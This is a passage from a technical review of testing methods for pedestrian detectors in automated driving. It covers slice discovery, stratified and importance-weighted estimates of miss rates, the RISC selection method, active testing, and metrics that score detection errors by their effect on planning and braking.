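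Misaligned sensors have a similar effect on distant objects. Hoss notes that a small error in a sensor's orientation causes a large offset far away. An error of 2 degrees shifts the measured position of a pedestrian 57 meters away by 2 meters, enough to prevent a match under nuScenes' rule. The distant slice then contains misses caused by measurement error. If the labels come from a drone or a roadside camera, they may also include people hidden from the car's own sensors. A high miss rate behind parked vans might then reflect the position of the car's camera rather than a fault in the model.

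Rechecking only the misses would bias the result, because it can remove misses but never add any. Annotators should check the same share of missed and detected pedestrians without knowing which is which. They should also look for unlabeled people, since a person whom both the annotators and the detector overlooked is not counted as a miss. These checks take so much work that a team can do them only for a short list of slices. For the benchmark in *GH-ESD*, annotators spent 1,500 hours on about 12,000 images, matching errors to 42 slice descriptions and correcting the labels. Errors in attributes such as clothing color also require either better labels or a correction like the one for CLIP's mistakes.

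### Whether people interpret slices correctly

Slice discovery tools often return a group of images and leave a person to say what they have in common. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether these descriptions are correct in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*. They trained a model to recognize objects in everyday photographs and produced 20 slices with DOMINO, 20 with a similar tool called PlaneSpot, and 20 by picking errors at random. Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 slices of 20 images and wrote down where they thought the model did badly.

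The researchers then searched for images that matched each description, whether or not the model had failed on them. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on these images was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy for that type of object. Of the 136 descriptions with at least 15 matching images, 51% were correct. The share was 73% for DOMINO, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random errors. Only DOMINO's advantage over random errors was statistically significant.

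Descriptions that fitted most of a slice's images were no more reliable than others. Those that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images in a slice from DOMINO or PlaneSpot were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of these tools' slices. The three students who saw each slice all agreed on its description for only a quarter of the slices. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the tools pick out the failures within a group and leave out similar images that the model handles well. If a slice contains ten missed cyclists in the rain, the detector may still have found hundreds of other cyclists in the rain.

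The 51% is uncertain. Some descriptions may have correctly identified a weakness of less than 20 points. The checks also used small samples, so some of the verdicts were due to chance. For example, six errors in 15 images give an interval of 20% to 64% for the error rate.

*VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) includes a slice built from failures. Six experts in driver assistance used the tool to examine detectors trained on everyday photographs. One suspected that snow was a problem and searched for "Car in the snow weather", a search that covers only the detector's errors. The expert adjusted it to return eight missed cars and five false alarms, and the tool then added correct detections that looked similar to these errors. The resulting recall of 0.27 corresponds to three cars found out of 11, and the expert concluded that snow-covered cars and low visibility can impair detection.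 This may be true, but the slice omits any car in the snow that the detector found unless it resembled one of the errors. A confidence interval can't correct for that omission. Yang and colleagues recommend collecting all the examples that fit a description before testing it.

The experts also traced some apparent weaknesses to labeling, such as trucks labeled as cars. The tool's written explanations could also be misleading. According to one, a dog detector was mistaking towels and pillows for parts of a dog, but the more likely problem was that these objects hid part of the animal.

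Later user studies have mostly asked what people think of the tools. Chen and colleagues asked four practitioners to compare HiBug2 with its predecessor. All four preferred HiBug2 on every criterion, but the study did not check whether the practitioners' conclusions about the model were right. Yan and colleagues also collected opinions, but they have stronger evidence from retraining a person detector. An extra round of training on images similar to eight slices chosen by experts raised its mean average precision from 0.754 to about 0.79, while an extra round on the original training data lowered it to 0.727. The slices were therefore useful for choosing training images, but nobody tested the explanations separately.

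### A procedure for confirming a weak slice

A tester can treat a slice from any search, or an expert's suspicion, as a hypothesis and check it in six steps:

1. Write the slice as a rule that annotators can apply without seeing the detector's output, such as "carries an open umbrella and is at least half visible". Fix the confidence threshold, the matching rule and the smallest gap in miss rate that would matter.
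2. Take drives that played no part in the search and collect every pedestrian who fits the rule, including those the detector found. Plan for about 70 independent pedestrians to confirm a miss rate of 20% against one of 10%. If five slices are under test, use the 1% level for each, which raises the number to about 110. Dependence within drives raises it further.
3. Remove near-duplicates and have annotators check the labels without knowing the detector's results.
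4. Calculate the gap between the miss rates inside and outside the slice. Resample whole drives to obtain an interval for the gap, and report how many people and drives the slice contains.
5. Match the pedestrians in the slice with similar ones outside it and calculate the gap again. If it disappears, look for a better description among the matched attributes and test that on further new drives.
6. Confirm the weakness if the interval from step 4 lies entirely above zero and the gap is large enough to matter. Rule it out if the whole interval lies below the smallest gap that would matter. In all other cases, record the slice as undecided and collect more data.

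## What a deliberately selected test set can prove

A deliberately selected test set can show that a particular failure exists or that the model meets a requirement in one condition. A confirmed weak slice is a real weakness of the model, but it doesn't show how often the model fails in everyday driving. The overall score doesn't show this either, because it depends on which scenes the tester added, such as hundreds of night scenes. With extra information about real driving, developers can also use the set to put a limit on the overall failure rate.

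### Three kinds of claim

If a model misses one correctly labeled pedestrian, that shows a failure exists, no matter how the tester found the image. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou et al., 2025) distinguishes debug testing, which looks for such faults in order to fix them, from acceptance testing, which measures how reliable a system already is. The number of faults found is a poor measure of reliability. The paper cites a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60% of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. A tester could fix hundreds of faults like these without making the product noticeably more reliable.

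Selected tests can be worse than random tests at finding faults. Zhao and colleagues model a tester who divides driving into conditions and runs the same number of tests in each. With 20 conditions and 1,000 tests, each condition gets 50. Suppose a model misses 10% of pedestrians in heavy fog, which makes up 0.1% of driving. The 50 fog tests have a 99.5% chance of revealing this fault, and 1,000 random tests have a 9.5% chance. But if the model misses 0.5% of pedestrians in dry daylight, which makes up 80% of driving, the 50 daylight tests have only a 22% chance of revealing it, and the random tests have a 98% chance. The daylight fault also causes 40 times as many misses on the road as the fog fault.

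A claim about one condition, such as a miss rate of at most 10% at night, requires a representative sample of pedestrians in that condition, but the share of night scenes in the whole test set doesn't matter. Test results carry over to the road only if the scenarios represent what happens there, as de Gelder, Hof and colleagues point out in *Scenario Parameter Generation Method and Scenario Representativeness Metric* (2022). If the selected night scenes are unusually hard for the model, the test is stricter and a pass is still valid. But a tester cannot assume that they are harder, because the detector in Hüger's experiment missed fewer pedestrians in the high-risk images than in the random ones.

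*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses separate tests for competence in known situations and for the overall crash rate. Its Driver Licensing Test has 14 types of scenario, such as another car cutting in. For cut-ins, the researchers sorted possible cases by how hard the automated car would have to brake, based on 11,701 recorded cut-ins, and chose more of the difficult ones. The car drives each case three times and fails if it crashes once. A pass shows basic competence, but three runs are too few to measure a failure rate. A car that crashes in one run out of five still has a 51% chance of completing all three without a crash.

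### Reweighting a half-night test set

To estimate the overall miss rate from a selected test set, the tester multiplies each slice's measured miss rate $\hat{e}_k$ by $W_k$, the slice's share of pedestrians on the road, and adds the results: $\hat{p} = \sum_k W_k\,\hat{e}_k$. In the day and night example, the current model's raw miss rate on a half-night test set is 22%. If 5% of pedestrians on the road appear at night, the weighted estimate is 5.8%, the same as on the original test set.

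The margin of error depends on how many pedestrians the tester takes from each slice:

$$\pm\,1.96\,\sqrt{\sum_k W_k^2\,\frac{\hat{e}_k(1-\hat{e}_k)}{n_k}}$$

For 1,000 independent pedestrians, the margins are as follows:

| Choice of pedestrians | Number at night | Margin, overall rate | Margin, night rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | About 50 | 1.45 points | 13.6 points |
| In proportion to real driving | 50 | 1.36 points | 13.6 points |
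| Neyman allocation | 116 | 1.31 points | 8.9 points |
| Half day, half night | 500 | 1.65 points | 4.3 points |

The half-night set gives a much more precise estimate of the night miss rate than a random sample of the same size, but a slightly less precise estimate of the overall rate, because most of this model's misses happen by day and the half-night set has fewer daytime pedestrians. Adding night scenes makes the overall estimate more precise when misses are concentrated at night. For example, if the miss rates were 0.1% by day and 20% at night, the overall estimate from a half-night set of 10,000 pedestrians would have a margin of error of 0.10 percentage points, half that of a random sample.

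Neyman allocation gives the smallest overall margin. It makes the number of samples in each slice proportional to the slice's size times the standard deviation within it, which for misses is $\sqrt{e_k(1-e_k)}$ (*TS-Neyman*, 2026). The tester therefore has to guess the miss rates in advance. In *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024) tested image classifiers and found that Neyman allocation can do worse than random sampling when the guesses are wrong. On one image collection, it assigned too few labels to the images on which the model seemed most confident, although the model's errors on those images varied considerably. As a safer method, they recommend grouping images by the predicted chance of a correct answer and sampling each group in proportion to its size. This reduced the number of labels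 needed by a factor of about ten on some collections and not at all on others.

Importance weighting applies the same idea to individual test cases. It weights each case by its probability on the road divided by its probability in the test. Liu and colleagues use this in their second test, the Driving Intelligence Test, which places the car in simulated traffic where dangerous maneuvers are more common than in reality. If the simulator produces an aggressive cut-in 100 times as often as real drivers do, a crash during such a cut-in counts as a hundredth of a crash. They estimate that Autoware, an open-source driving system, would crash 3.01 times per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate.

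Reweighting is less helpful when the tester wants to prove a very low failure rate and the model passes every test. The 95% upper limit on the overall rate is then approximately

$$p_U \approx 3\,\max_k \frac{W_k}{n_k}$$

because the data cannot rule out that all the remaining failures are in the slice with the fewest tests relative to its share of driving. For 30,000 interactions without a miss, half of them at night, the limit is 3 × 0.95/15,000, or about 1 in 5,300. If only 5% of the interactions were at night, as on the road, it would be 1 in 10,000, in line with the 3/*n* bound. The half-night set does lower the limit for night driving itself from 1 in 500 to 1 in 5,000. But no choice of slices reduces the number of failure-free tests needed for an overall limit unless the tester has other evidence that the model does well in everyday driving.

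### What can make the weighted estimate wrong

The share of each situation in real driving is often uncertain. In the day and night example, the estimated miss rate is 4% plus 36 percentage points times the share of pedestrians who appear at night. If that share is 10% instead of 5%, the estimate rises from 5.8% to 7.6%. The tester can state how far a claim depends on this share. The miss rate stays within a 6% limit only if at most 5.6% of pedestrians appear at night, before allowing for the margin of error. Zhao and colleagues add that the mix of situations changes over time, for example because of new roads and roadworks.

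A slice's miss rate can't be estimated if the test set has no examples of it, but it can be bounded. If the test set contains no heavy fog, the tester can assume that the model misses every person in heavy fog. If heavy fog makes up 0.1% of driving, this adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the overall miss rate. That hardly matters for an estimate of 5.8%, but it is ten times an allowed failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

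Biased selection within a slice is harder to notice. If the tester picked night scenes that looked difficult, the measured night rate might be 60% instead of 40%, and the weighted estimate would rise to 6.8%. Knowing the exact share of night driving would not correct this, because the ordinary night scenes are missing from the data. The tester has to draw scenes at random within each slice or record each scene's probability of being chosen.

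Large weights make the estimate unstable. Suppose 95% of driving happens in the daytime, but a test set has 990 night pedestrians and only ten daytime ones. A single miss among those ten raises the estimated miss rate by 9.5 percentage points. If the model misses none of them, the estimate is far too low.

Simulated slices add another source of error. In a hypothetical example by Zhao and colleagues, a car has 17 near-misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%). The testers accept a simulator if its rate is probably within two percentage points of the real one. Their 50,000 simulated scenarios then give a rate of 2.83%, with a 95% interval of 2.69% to 2.98%. This interval covers only chance variation in the simulator. If the simulator is off by up to two points, the road rate could be anywhere from about 0.8% to 4.8%. The 500 road scenarios alone give an interval of 1.8% to 5.0%, so the simulation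 adds little information about the overall rate, although it may reveal new failures.

### RISC and the 98.5% discovery rate

Hüger's experiment was a trial of a selection method called RISC (Risk-Informed Slice Coverage). A language model first proposed conditions that might endanger pedestrians, and Hüger kept six that a program could recognize from simple image statistics or a detector's output. A seventh, interactions at crosswalks, had no reliable signal of this kind. Each slice received a weight based on how severe a miss would be, how common the condition is, how hard pedestrians are to detect in it, and how likely people are to trust the system too much. The risk score of an image *x* is

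$$r(x) = \sum_i w_i\,z_i(x) + \lambda\,u(x)$$

where $z_i(x)$ is 1 if the image belongs to slice *i* and 0 otherwise, and $w_i$ is the slice's weight. The optional last term can add other evidence, such as the detector's uncertainty. From 1,000 images in the Zenseact Open Dataset, RISC selected the 200 with the highest scores:

| Slice | Weight | Images in the pool | In the random 200 | In the RISC 200 |
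|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian close to a vehicle | 0.23 | 122 | 30 | 122 |
| Night | 0.19 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Small or distant pedestrian | 0.15 | 249 | 47 | 166 |
| Glare | 0.11 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Crowd | 0.08 | 26 | 4 | 25 |
| Motion blur | 0.05 | 100 | 19 | 21 |

Hüger's main measure is critical failure discovery, the share of selected images that belong to a risk slice and contain at least one missed pedestrian. It was 34.0% for random selection, 35.0% for a simple set of hand-written rules and 98.5% for RISC.

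Most of this difference follows from the definition of a critical failure. Of the 1,000 images, 634 belong to no risk slice, so they cannot count as critical failures, however many pedestrians the detector misses in them. A random set of 200 contains about 73 risk-slice images on average, so its expected score cannot exceed 36.6%. RISC filled its whole set from the 366 risk-slice images, so its maximum was 100%. Random selection reached about 93% of its expected maximum, and RISC reached 98.5% of its maximum. Choosing 200 of the 366 risk-slice images at random would probably have done almost as well as ranking them.

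The measure is also easy to satisfy with such a weak detector. The 166 selected images with small or distant pedestrians contained 2,210 people, about 13 per image, and the detector missed 1,912 of them. At that miss rate, almost any image with that many people will contain a miss. A detector that misses 5% of pedestrians would better test whether the ranking finds failures.

The selected set also cannot provide an overall miss rate, even for the 1,000 images. The 634 images outside the risk slices could not be selected, so reweighting the selected images cannot account for them. Hüger calls the results "audit-yield diagnostics" rather than unbiased estimates, and suggests adding random controls and a quota for each slice.

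Changing the selection would let the tester estimate the miss rate for the whole pool. The program has already tagged every image, so the tester could draw 100 at random from the 366 in risk slices and 100 from the other 634. Each image from the first group would then represent 3.66 images, and each from the second 6.34. The estimate would be the weighted number of missed pedestrians divided by the weighted number of all pedestrians. Wrong tags would make it less precise but would not bias it, because the tester would still know each image's probability of selection.

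### Reporting thin coverage beside each result

RISC also requires the tester to publish every measured result and to state where a critical slice has too little data to support a conclusion. In this experiment, the selected set had two night images and no glare images. The pool contained three glare images, but an image with glare alone scores 0.11, less than one with a small pedestrian, and there were more than enough small-pedestrian images to fill the set. The hand-written rules, which looked almost no better than random selection on the main measure, had picked all three glare images and both night images.

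The number of images alone is not enough to judge how well a test set covers a slice. The RISC set contains every image in the pool tagged for a pedestrian close to a vehicle, so its miss rate for that slice equals the pool's. It contains 166 of the pool's 249 images of small pedestrians and over-represents those with additional risks, so its miss rate may differ from that of the whole slice. A report should therefore also state how the tester chose the images.

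Hüger sets no minimum number of examples. A tester can use the confidence interval instead and call a slice undecided if the interval includes both acceptable and unacceptable miss rates. Ten pedestrians without a miss, for example, are compatible with a true miss rate of up to 26%. For the half-night test set, a qualified report might read:

| Condition | Share of real driving | Pedestrians tested | Miss rate | Requirement of at most 10% |
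|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 95% (estimated) | 500, at random | 4%, margin 1.7 points | Met |
| Night | 5% (estimated) | 500, at random | 40%, margin 4.3 points | Not met |
| Heavy fog, day or night | 0.1% (estimated) | None | Unknown | Undecided |

A team that follows ISO/PAS 8800 can then trace the gap in fog to the safety requirement it affects.

### A driver's test with 118 cases

Some methods select everyday and critical driving together and choose the weights as part of the design. *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems* (Qian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) starts from recordings of ordinary US drivers over 33 million miles. The pool contains 55,920 segments of normal driving and 90 crashes, each 15 seconds long. For each segment, 48 numbers describe the motion of the car and the nearest vehicle. An algorithm picked 118 cases that differ strongly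 from one another, 77 of them from the most unusual 1% of the pool. A second step weighted the cases so that the weighted set resembles the whole pool.

An automated car drives all 118 cases. The tester adds up the weights of the cases in which it crashes, divides by the weighted distance and compares the result with the human crash rate, after correcting for the extra crashes in the pool. In one demonstration, five failures in common situations gave a risk 13.9 times that of human drivers, while five on bumpy stretches with few vehicles nearby gave a risk close to zero because such driving is rare. An estimate of the overall rate should behave this way, but it means that a few heavily weighted cases largely decide the result.

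As a check, Qian and colleagues applied the method to the human drivers, for whom the relative risk should be 1, and got 1.18, with a 95% interval of 0.44 to 3.14. The method is consistent with its own data but imprecise. With an interval this wide, an automated car would need an estimate below about 0.37 to show that it is safer than human drivers. A car that passed every case would have an estimate of zero, and the interval formula, which uses the logarithm of the estimate, would give no usable upper limit.

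Early service records can bias comparisons with human drivers because companies choose safe environments for their first deployments, as Feng Guo, one of the researchers, notes in Virginia Tech's *Researchers work to create the ultimate driver’s test for automated vehicles*. The test avoids this by using a shared set of cases from ordinary driving. A test for a perception model would need different attributes, however. None of the 48 numbers describes light, weather or pedestrians, so a set could match the pool on all 48 and still contain no night driving. The researchers also excluded crashes that involved no other moving vehicle.

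### Estimating a crash rate from 20 scenarios

Li, He and colleagues (2024), in *Few-Shot Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Scenario Similarity Learning*, use even fewer cases. They simulate another car cutting in and describe each scenario by the distance between the cars and their relative speed. Before the test, they run four simple driver models through the scenarios. An algorithm uses the results to look for the set of 5, 10 or 20 scenarios with the smallest worst-case error across the four models. It weights each scenario by how many similar ones occur on the road.

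The first car tested crashed in 0.297% of cut-ins, so ten random tests would show no crash 97% of the time. The new method's average relative error was 24.2% with five scenarios, 20.4% with ten and 12.6% with 20. The method works because crashes occur at short distances and high closing speeds, so a few tests near the boundary show where the car starts to fail. The method guarantees a limit on its error only if the car behaves like a mixture of the four driver models.

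A pedestrian detector's misses depend on clothing, background, pose and many other properties, so it has no such simple boundary and 20 images could not show where it begins to fail.

### Choosing the next label from the results so far

Active testing is useful when recordings are plentiful but labels are expensive. A program estimates how likely the model is to fail on each unlabeled image and picks images at random, with a higher probability for likely failures. Annotators label each chosen image, and the program can update its estimates before the next choice. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a plain average over the chosen items is biased. Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, build on an estimator called LURE that removes the bias:

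$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} V_m\,\ell_m, \qquad V_m = 1 - \frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(1 - \frac{1}{r_m}\right)$$

*N* is the number of images in the pool and *M* the number of labels. $\ell_m$ is 1 if the model fails on the *m*-th chosen image and 0 otherwise. $r_m$ is the probability with which the program picked that image, divided by the average probability for all the images still available. If every image is equally likely to be picked, all the weights $V_m$ equal 1. In a pool of 10,000 images with 200 labels, a first image picked with ten times the average probability gets a weight of 0.12, and one picked with a tenth of the average gets 9.8. A failure on the image with weight 9.8 adds 4.9 percentage points to the estimated failure rate.

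Ashouritaklimi and colleagues select some images uniformly at random so that every image has a chance of being chosen. If 10% of the choices are made this way, no image's weight can exceed 10. RISC uses a fixed ranking, which lacks this safeguard.

The method also uses a second model to label the whole pool. For each chosen image, the program compares the actual result of the test with the result implied by the second model's label, and uses the difference to correct the estimate. Accurate labels from the second model narrow the margin of error. If the second model overlooks the same pedestrians as the model under test, the margin widens but the estimate remains unbiased, provided the strength of the correction is fixed in advance. This is safer than treating the second model's labels as ground truth. The experiments covered image classification and numerical prediction, so the method's benefit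 for pedestrian detection is still unknown.

Active testing estimates the failure rate for the pool it samples from, and *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) defines its goal the same way. If the pool is an archive that engineers filled with interesting drives, even an unbiased estimate for the archive is a biased estimate of the failure rate on the road. A developer can avoid this by recording randomly chosen drives in service and using active testing only to decide which recordings to label.

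## Whether a missed pedestrian changes how the car drives

Even an unbiased miss rate counts a pedestrian on the far sidewalk the same as a child in the car's lane. A tester can instead judge a slice by how its misses would affect driving, such as how often the car would have to brake hard or would hit someone. A slice that does poorly on one measure can do well on the other.

### Component tests and driving tests

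A component test is fast because it runs the detector alone on stored recordings. In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) put 16 lidar detectors into the same simulated car. Computing the detection scores took about four minutes, while driving a single model through the test routes took three days. Component tests are also repeatable, whereas the situation on real roads is different each time, as *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (Philion, Kar and Fidler, 2020) points out. A component test also makes the cause of a failure easier to find. If a detector misses a pedestrian in the dark, the developer knows which part to improve, whereas a collision could come from any part of the car.

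The argument for driving tests is that other parts of the car may compensate for a perception error. Schreier and colleagues' software, for example, passes an object to the planner only after tracking it for four consecutive frames. A false alarm that lasts three frames therefore has no effect, but at 20 frames per second, the software passes on a real pedestrian at least 0.15 seconds after first detecting them. Radar may detect a pedestrian the camera missed, and hard braking can make up for a late detection. Only a test of the whole system, like SMIRK's system tests, shows whether the other parts do compensate for the error.

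Good detection also doesn't guarantee good driving. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tested driving models in CARLA on pairs of routes that differ in one unfamiliar element. PlanT 2.0, which receives the true positions of all objects from the simulator, succeeded on 85% of the familiar routes and 58% of the unfamiliar ones. Another model, TransFuser++, detected a vehicle blocking the road but planned to continue at full speed and crashed. It also misjudged which way some parked cars were facing, but sometimes still steered around them.

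Swapping one part of a driving system at a time can help locate the fault. In *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, Look (2026) kept the perception network of the driving model UniAD and replaced only its planner. Look tested the planners in HUGSIM, a simulator that reconstructs real drives and adds other cars to them. UniAD's own planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of these (17%), the best of 16 conventional planners completed the route, so Look attributes those crashes to UniAD's planner. This is good evidence but not conclusive, because the perception network receives different images when the car steers differently. The other 151 crashes could be due to perception, weaknesses that both planners share, or situations that no planner could handle.

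### Comparing the plan with and without the errors

Philion and colleagues propose a compromise that uses stored recordings but scores detection errors by their effect on a plan. They trained a neural network to predict where a driver would go in the next four seconds, given a map and the objects seen in the past two. The network divides the area around the car into squares of 30 centimeters and assigns each a probability. The tester runs it once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, then calculates the planning KL-divergence (PKL):

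$$\text{PKL} = \sum_{t}\sum_{k} P_t(k)\,\ln\frac{P_t(k)}{Q_t(k)}$$

$P_t(k)$ is the probability that the car is in square *k* at time *t* when the plan is based on the true objects, and $Q_t(k)$ is that probability when the plan is based on the detected objects. A perfect detector scores 0, and higher scores are worse.

In a simplified example, the planner predicts the car's position at a single moment, either before or beyond a crosswalk. When it is given a pedestrian on the crosswalk, the planner assigns a 90% probability to stopping before it. If the detector misses the pedestrian, this probability falls to 10%, and the PKL is 0.9 ln 9 + 0.1 ln (1/9), or 1.76. If the pedestrian is on the far sidewalk and the miss only lowers the probability of stopping from 10% to 8%, the PKL is about 0.003. Both misses count equally toward the miss rate.

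Philion and colleagues compared PKL with human judgment on 75 scenes where it conflicted with the nuScenes Detection Score. That score combines average precision with errors in position, size, orientation and speed. For each scene, people saw two sets of faulty detections and chose the more dangerous one. PKL matched 79% of their 730 answers, although some comments suggest that not everyone understood the task.

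PKL assumes that other road users do not react to the car during the four seconds. It also depends on the planner: if the planner ignores pedestrians, missing them costs nothing. Guo, Caesar and colleagues (2020), in *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics*, found a more practical problem when they applied PKL to entries in the nuScenes detection challenge:

| Detector | Mean average precision, all scenes | Night | Median PKL, all scenes | Night |
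|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noah | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| MEGVII | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| MonoDIS | 0.30 | 0.08 | 1.79 | 1.22 |

Night is a weak slice for all three detectors by average precision but a strong one by PKL. Guo and colleagues suggest that this is because there are fewer objects at night, especially pedestrians, which makes planning easier. A slice's PKL therefore reflects the difficulty of the driving as well as the quality of the detector, so it is safer to compare detectors on the same slice than to compare slices. Using the median is also a problem, because it could be excellent even if a detector missed someone directly ahead in 10% of night scenes.

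Schreier and colleagues tested whether scores of this kind predict driving. They measured the average distance between the path planned from true objects and the path planned from detected ones, rather than PKL itself. Across the 16 detectors, this distance had a correlation of 0.77 with the number of collisions, compared with 0.90 for ordinary average precision. Giving nearby objects more weight in average precision raised its correlation to 0.955. These results favor simple detection scores, but they come from one planner and 16 detectors, half of which were earlier versions of the other half. They also compare averages over whole routes, so they do not show whether average precision would identify the misses that cause collisions.

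### Weighting errors by relevance

Testers can also weight errors directly, without a planner. Breitenstein, Heidecker and colleagues (2023), in *What Does Really Count?*, do this for segmentation. They give each wrongly labeled pixel *i* a weight *w(i)* and calculate

$$\text{IoU}_w = \frac{\text{TP}}{\text{TP} + \sum_{i \in \text{errors}} w(i)}$$

where TP is the number of correctly labeled pixels of a class. With 60 correct and 40 wrong pixels, the ordinary IoU is 0.60. If every error has a weight of 2, the score falls to 0.43, and with a weight of 0.5 it rises to 0.75. The weights combine several criteria, including crowding, the network's uncertainty, unusual locations, the cost of the accidents that a confusion could cause, and the time to collision.

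Three of these criteria work against the purpose of a safety test because they reduce the weight of what may be the worst miss, a lone pedestrian in the lane whom the network confidently labels as road. Breitenstein and colleagues give errors a higher weight when the network was uncertain, so a confident error gets a low one. They judge whether a location is unusual by the predicted class, and "road" is a normal label for the lane ahead. A person walking alone also scores low on crowding. The time to collision and the accident cost can offset these low scores, but only if their weights are large enough. The method seems better suited to its other purpose, finding difficult images for training.

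### Measuring errors in braking and steering

Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, express errors in physical units. If a car approaches an object at a constant closing speed Δ*v* from a distance *R*, it can avoid a collision by braking at

$$a = \frac{(\Delta v)^2}{2\,(R - \Delta v\,t_r)}$$

where $t_r$ is the reaction time, which they set at 0.3 seconds. They use this calculation in two of their three measures:

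- Maximum deceleration rate (MDR) is for missed objects. It is the hardest braking that the object would have required at any moment while the detector was missing it, up to a limit of 10 m/s². The full version also allows for the object's own acceleration.
- False speed reduction (FSR) is for phantom objects, which the detector reports although nothing is there. It is the average braking required multiplied by how long the phantom lasts.
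- Lateral evasion acceleration (LEA) is for both. It is the sideways acceleration needed to steer clear, $2\,\Delta y/(t_c - t_r)^2$, where Δ*y* is the sideways distance the car must move and $t_c$ the time until the predicted collision.

A reachability test, similar in principle to Topan and colleagues' safety zones, first selects the objects that could collide with the car within five seconds. Kaul and colleagues call a miss critical at an MDR of 4 m/s² or more and imminent above 6 m/s². They call a phantom critical at an FSR of 2.5 m/s or more.

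They applied the measures to three detection systems on nuScenes and Argoverse 2, and reported that 65% to 93% of errors fell below the chosen criticality thresholds. For missed vehicles alone, the share calculated from their counts is 68% to 81%, depending on the system, dataset and type of vehicle. The measures can also change how systems compare. On nuScenes, AB3DMOT produced fewer phantom cars than CenterPoint (36,239 compared with 40,172), but its phantoms lasted longer and their total FSR was about 50% higher.

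The number of serious misses depends heavily on the test used to select them. The reachability test selected 98% of the missed objects because it does not account for lanes or road edges. About 90% of the missed cars that counted as critical on nuScenes were outside the automated car's path, typically more than 20 meters to the side. A stricter test, which checks whether the two vehicles would overlap if each followed a single predicted path, reduced the number of critical or imminent misses from 2,946 to 47. The stricter test can fail to flag collisions that result from a later turn, so the right number is probably between the two.

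Kaul and colleagues scored only cars and trucks. Their results therefore don't show what share of missed pedestrians is harmless.

### One pedestrian detected late

The formulas also work for a pedestrian. Suppose a car is traveling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) when a person steps into its lane 40 meters ahead. The pedestrian moves across the road, so the closing speed is the car's own speed. If the car doesn't slow down before the first detection, the braking required is:

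| Distance at first detection | Delay | Braking required | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | None | 2.7 m/s² | Moderate |
| 30 m | 0.7 s | 3.7 m/s² | Moderate |
| 20 m | 1.4 s | 6.1 m/s² | Imminent |
| 15 m | 1.8 s | 8.9 m/s² | Imminent |
| 13 m | 1.9 s | 10.9 m/s² | Beyond the limit |

The first 0.7 seconds of delay add 1.0 m/s² to the braking required, and the next 0.7 seconds add 2.4. At ten frames per second, each delay is about seven missed frames, so both would lower frame recall by the same amount. At 13 meters, even braking at 10 m/s² leaves the car moving at about 15 km/h when it reaches the pedestrian.

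The result also depends on the car and the road. If the reaction time is 0.5 seconds instead of 0.3, a car that detects the pedestrian at 20 meters must brake at 7.4 m/s² to stop in time. If the reaction time is 0.3 seconds but the road is wet and the car can brake at only 5 m/s², it would hit the pedestrian at about 21 km/h.

The steering measure is even more sensitive to assumptions. Suppose a pedestrian half a meter wide is in the middle of the lane, 20 meters ahead of a car that would reach that point in 1.44 seconds. With Kaul and colleagues' values of 1.8 meters for the car's width and 0.5 meters for the safety margin, the car has to move 1.65 meters sideways, which requires an acceleration of 2.5 m/s². But if the pedestrian is walking at 1.5 m/s, the formula gives an LEA of zero, because at that speed they would be clear of the car in time. The miss then appears harmless, but it would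 be serious if the pedestrian saw the car and froze.

### What a recording cannot show

All of these scores are open-loop, meaning that the recording continues unchanged whatever the model detects or plans. In a closed-loop test, the car's actions change what happens next. An open-loop score can therefore hide a dangerous miss. Suppose the human driver in the recording saw the pedestrian at 40 meters and braked gently. At 20 meters, the recorded car has slowed to 37 km/h and needs only a moderate deceleration of 3.2 m/s² to stop. A car that relied on a detector that first detected the pedestrian at 20 meters would still be going 50 km/h and would need 6.1 m/s².

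FSR can overstate the effect of phantom detections for the same reason. The highest FSR in Kaul and colleagues' results is 200 m/s, or 720 km/h, which is more than any car could lose by braking. A real car would slow down or stop at the first phantom detections, and the later ones would require little or no further braking. FSR is therefore a score for ranking, not an estimate of lost speed. Kaul and colleagues recommend their measures for finding errors worth examining, not for safety certification or as a substitute for closed-loop validation.

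Tests of whole driving models show that a smaller prediction error does not always mean better driving. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018) found that the average error in predicting a human driver's actions is only weakly related to driving quality. In *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026), one model's plans were closer to the human path in runs that ended in a collision (a median of 1.2 meters away) than in completed runs (2.0 meters).

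*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao et al., 2026) compared open-loop and closed-loop tests on turns at junctions. On NAVSIM, which scores short plans made from recorded or pre-rendered views, four models planned 86% to 95% of the turns successfully. When the same models had to drive the turns in closed-loop simulators, they passed 9% to 68%. Small errors inside the junction seem to explain part of the gap. Rotating the car by 4 degrees at the entrance made three models fail between a fifth and a third of the turns they had otherwise passed. An open-loop test starts each plan at or near a position the human driver reached, so the model's own errors never accumulate.

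Closed-loop tests have errors of their own, such as unrealistic images and other road users who react wrongly. Their overall scores can also hide weak slices, just as an average miss rate can. Gao and colleagues found that two models with the same HUGSIM score of 0.46 passed 51% and 68% of the turns.

### Slices when there is no list of objects

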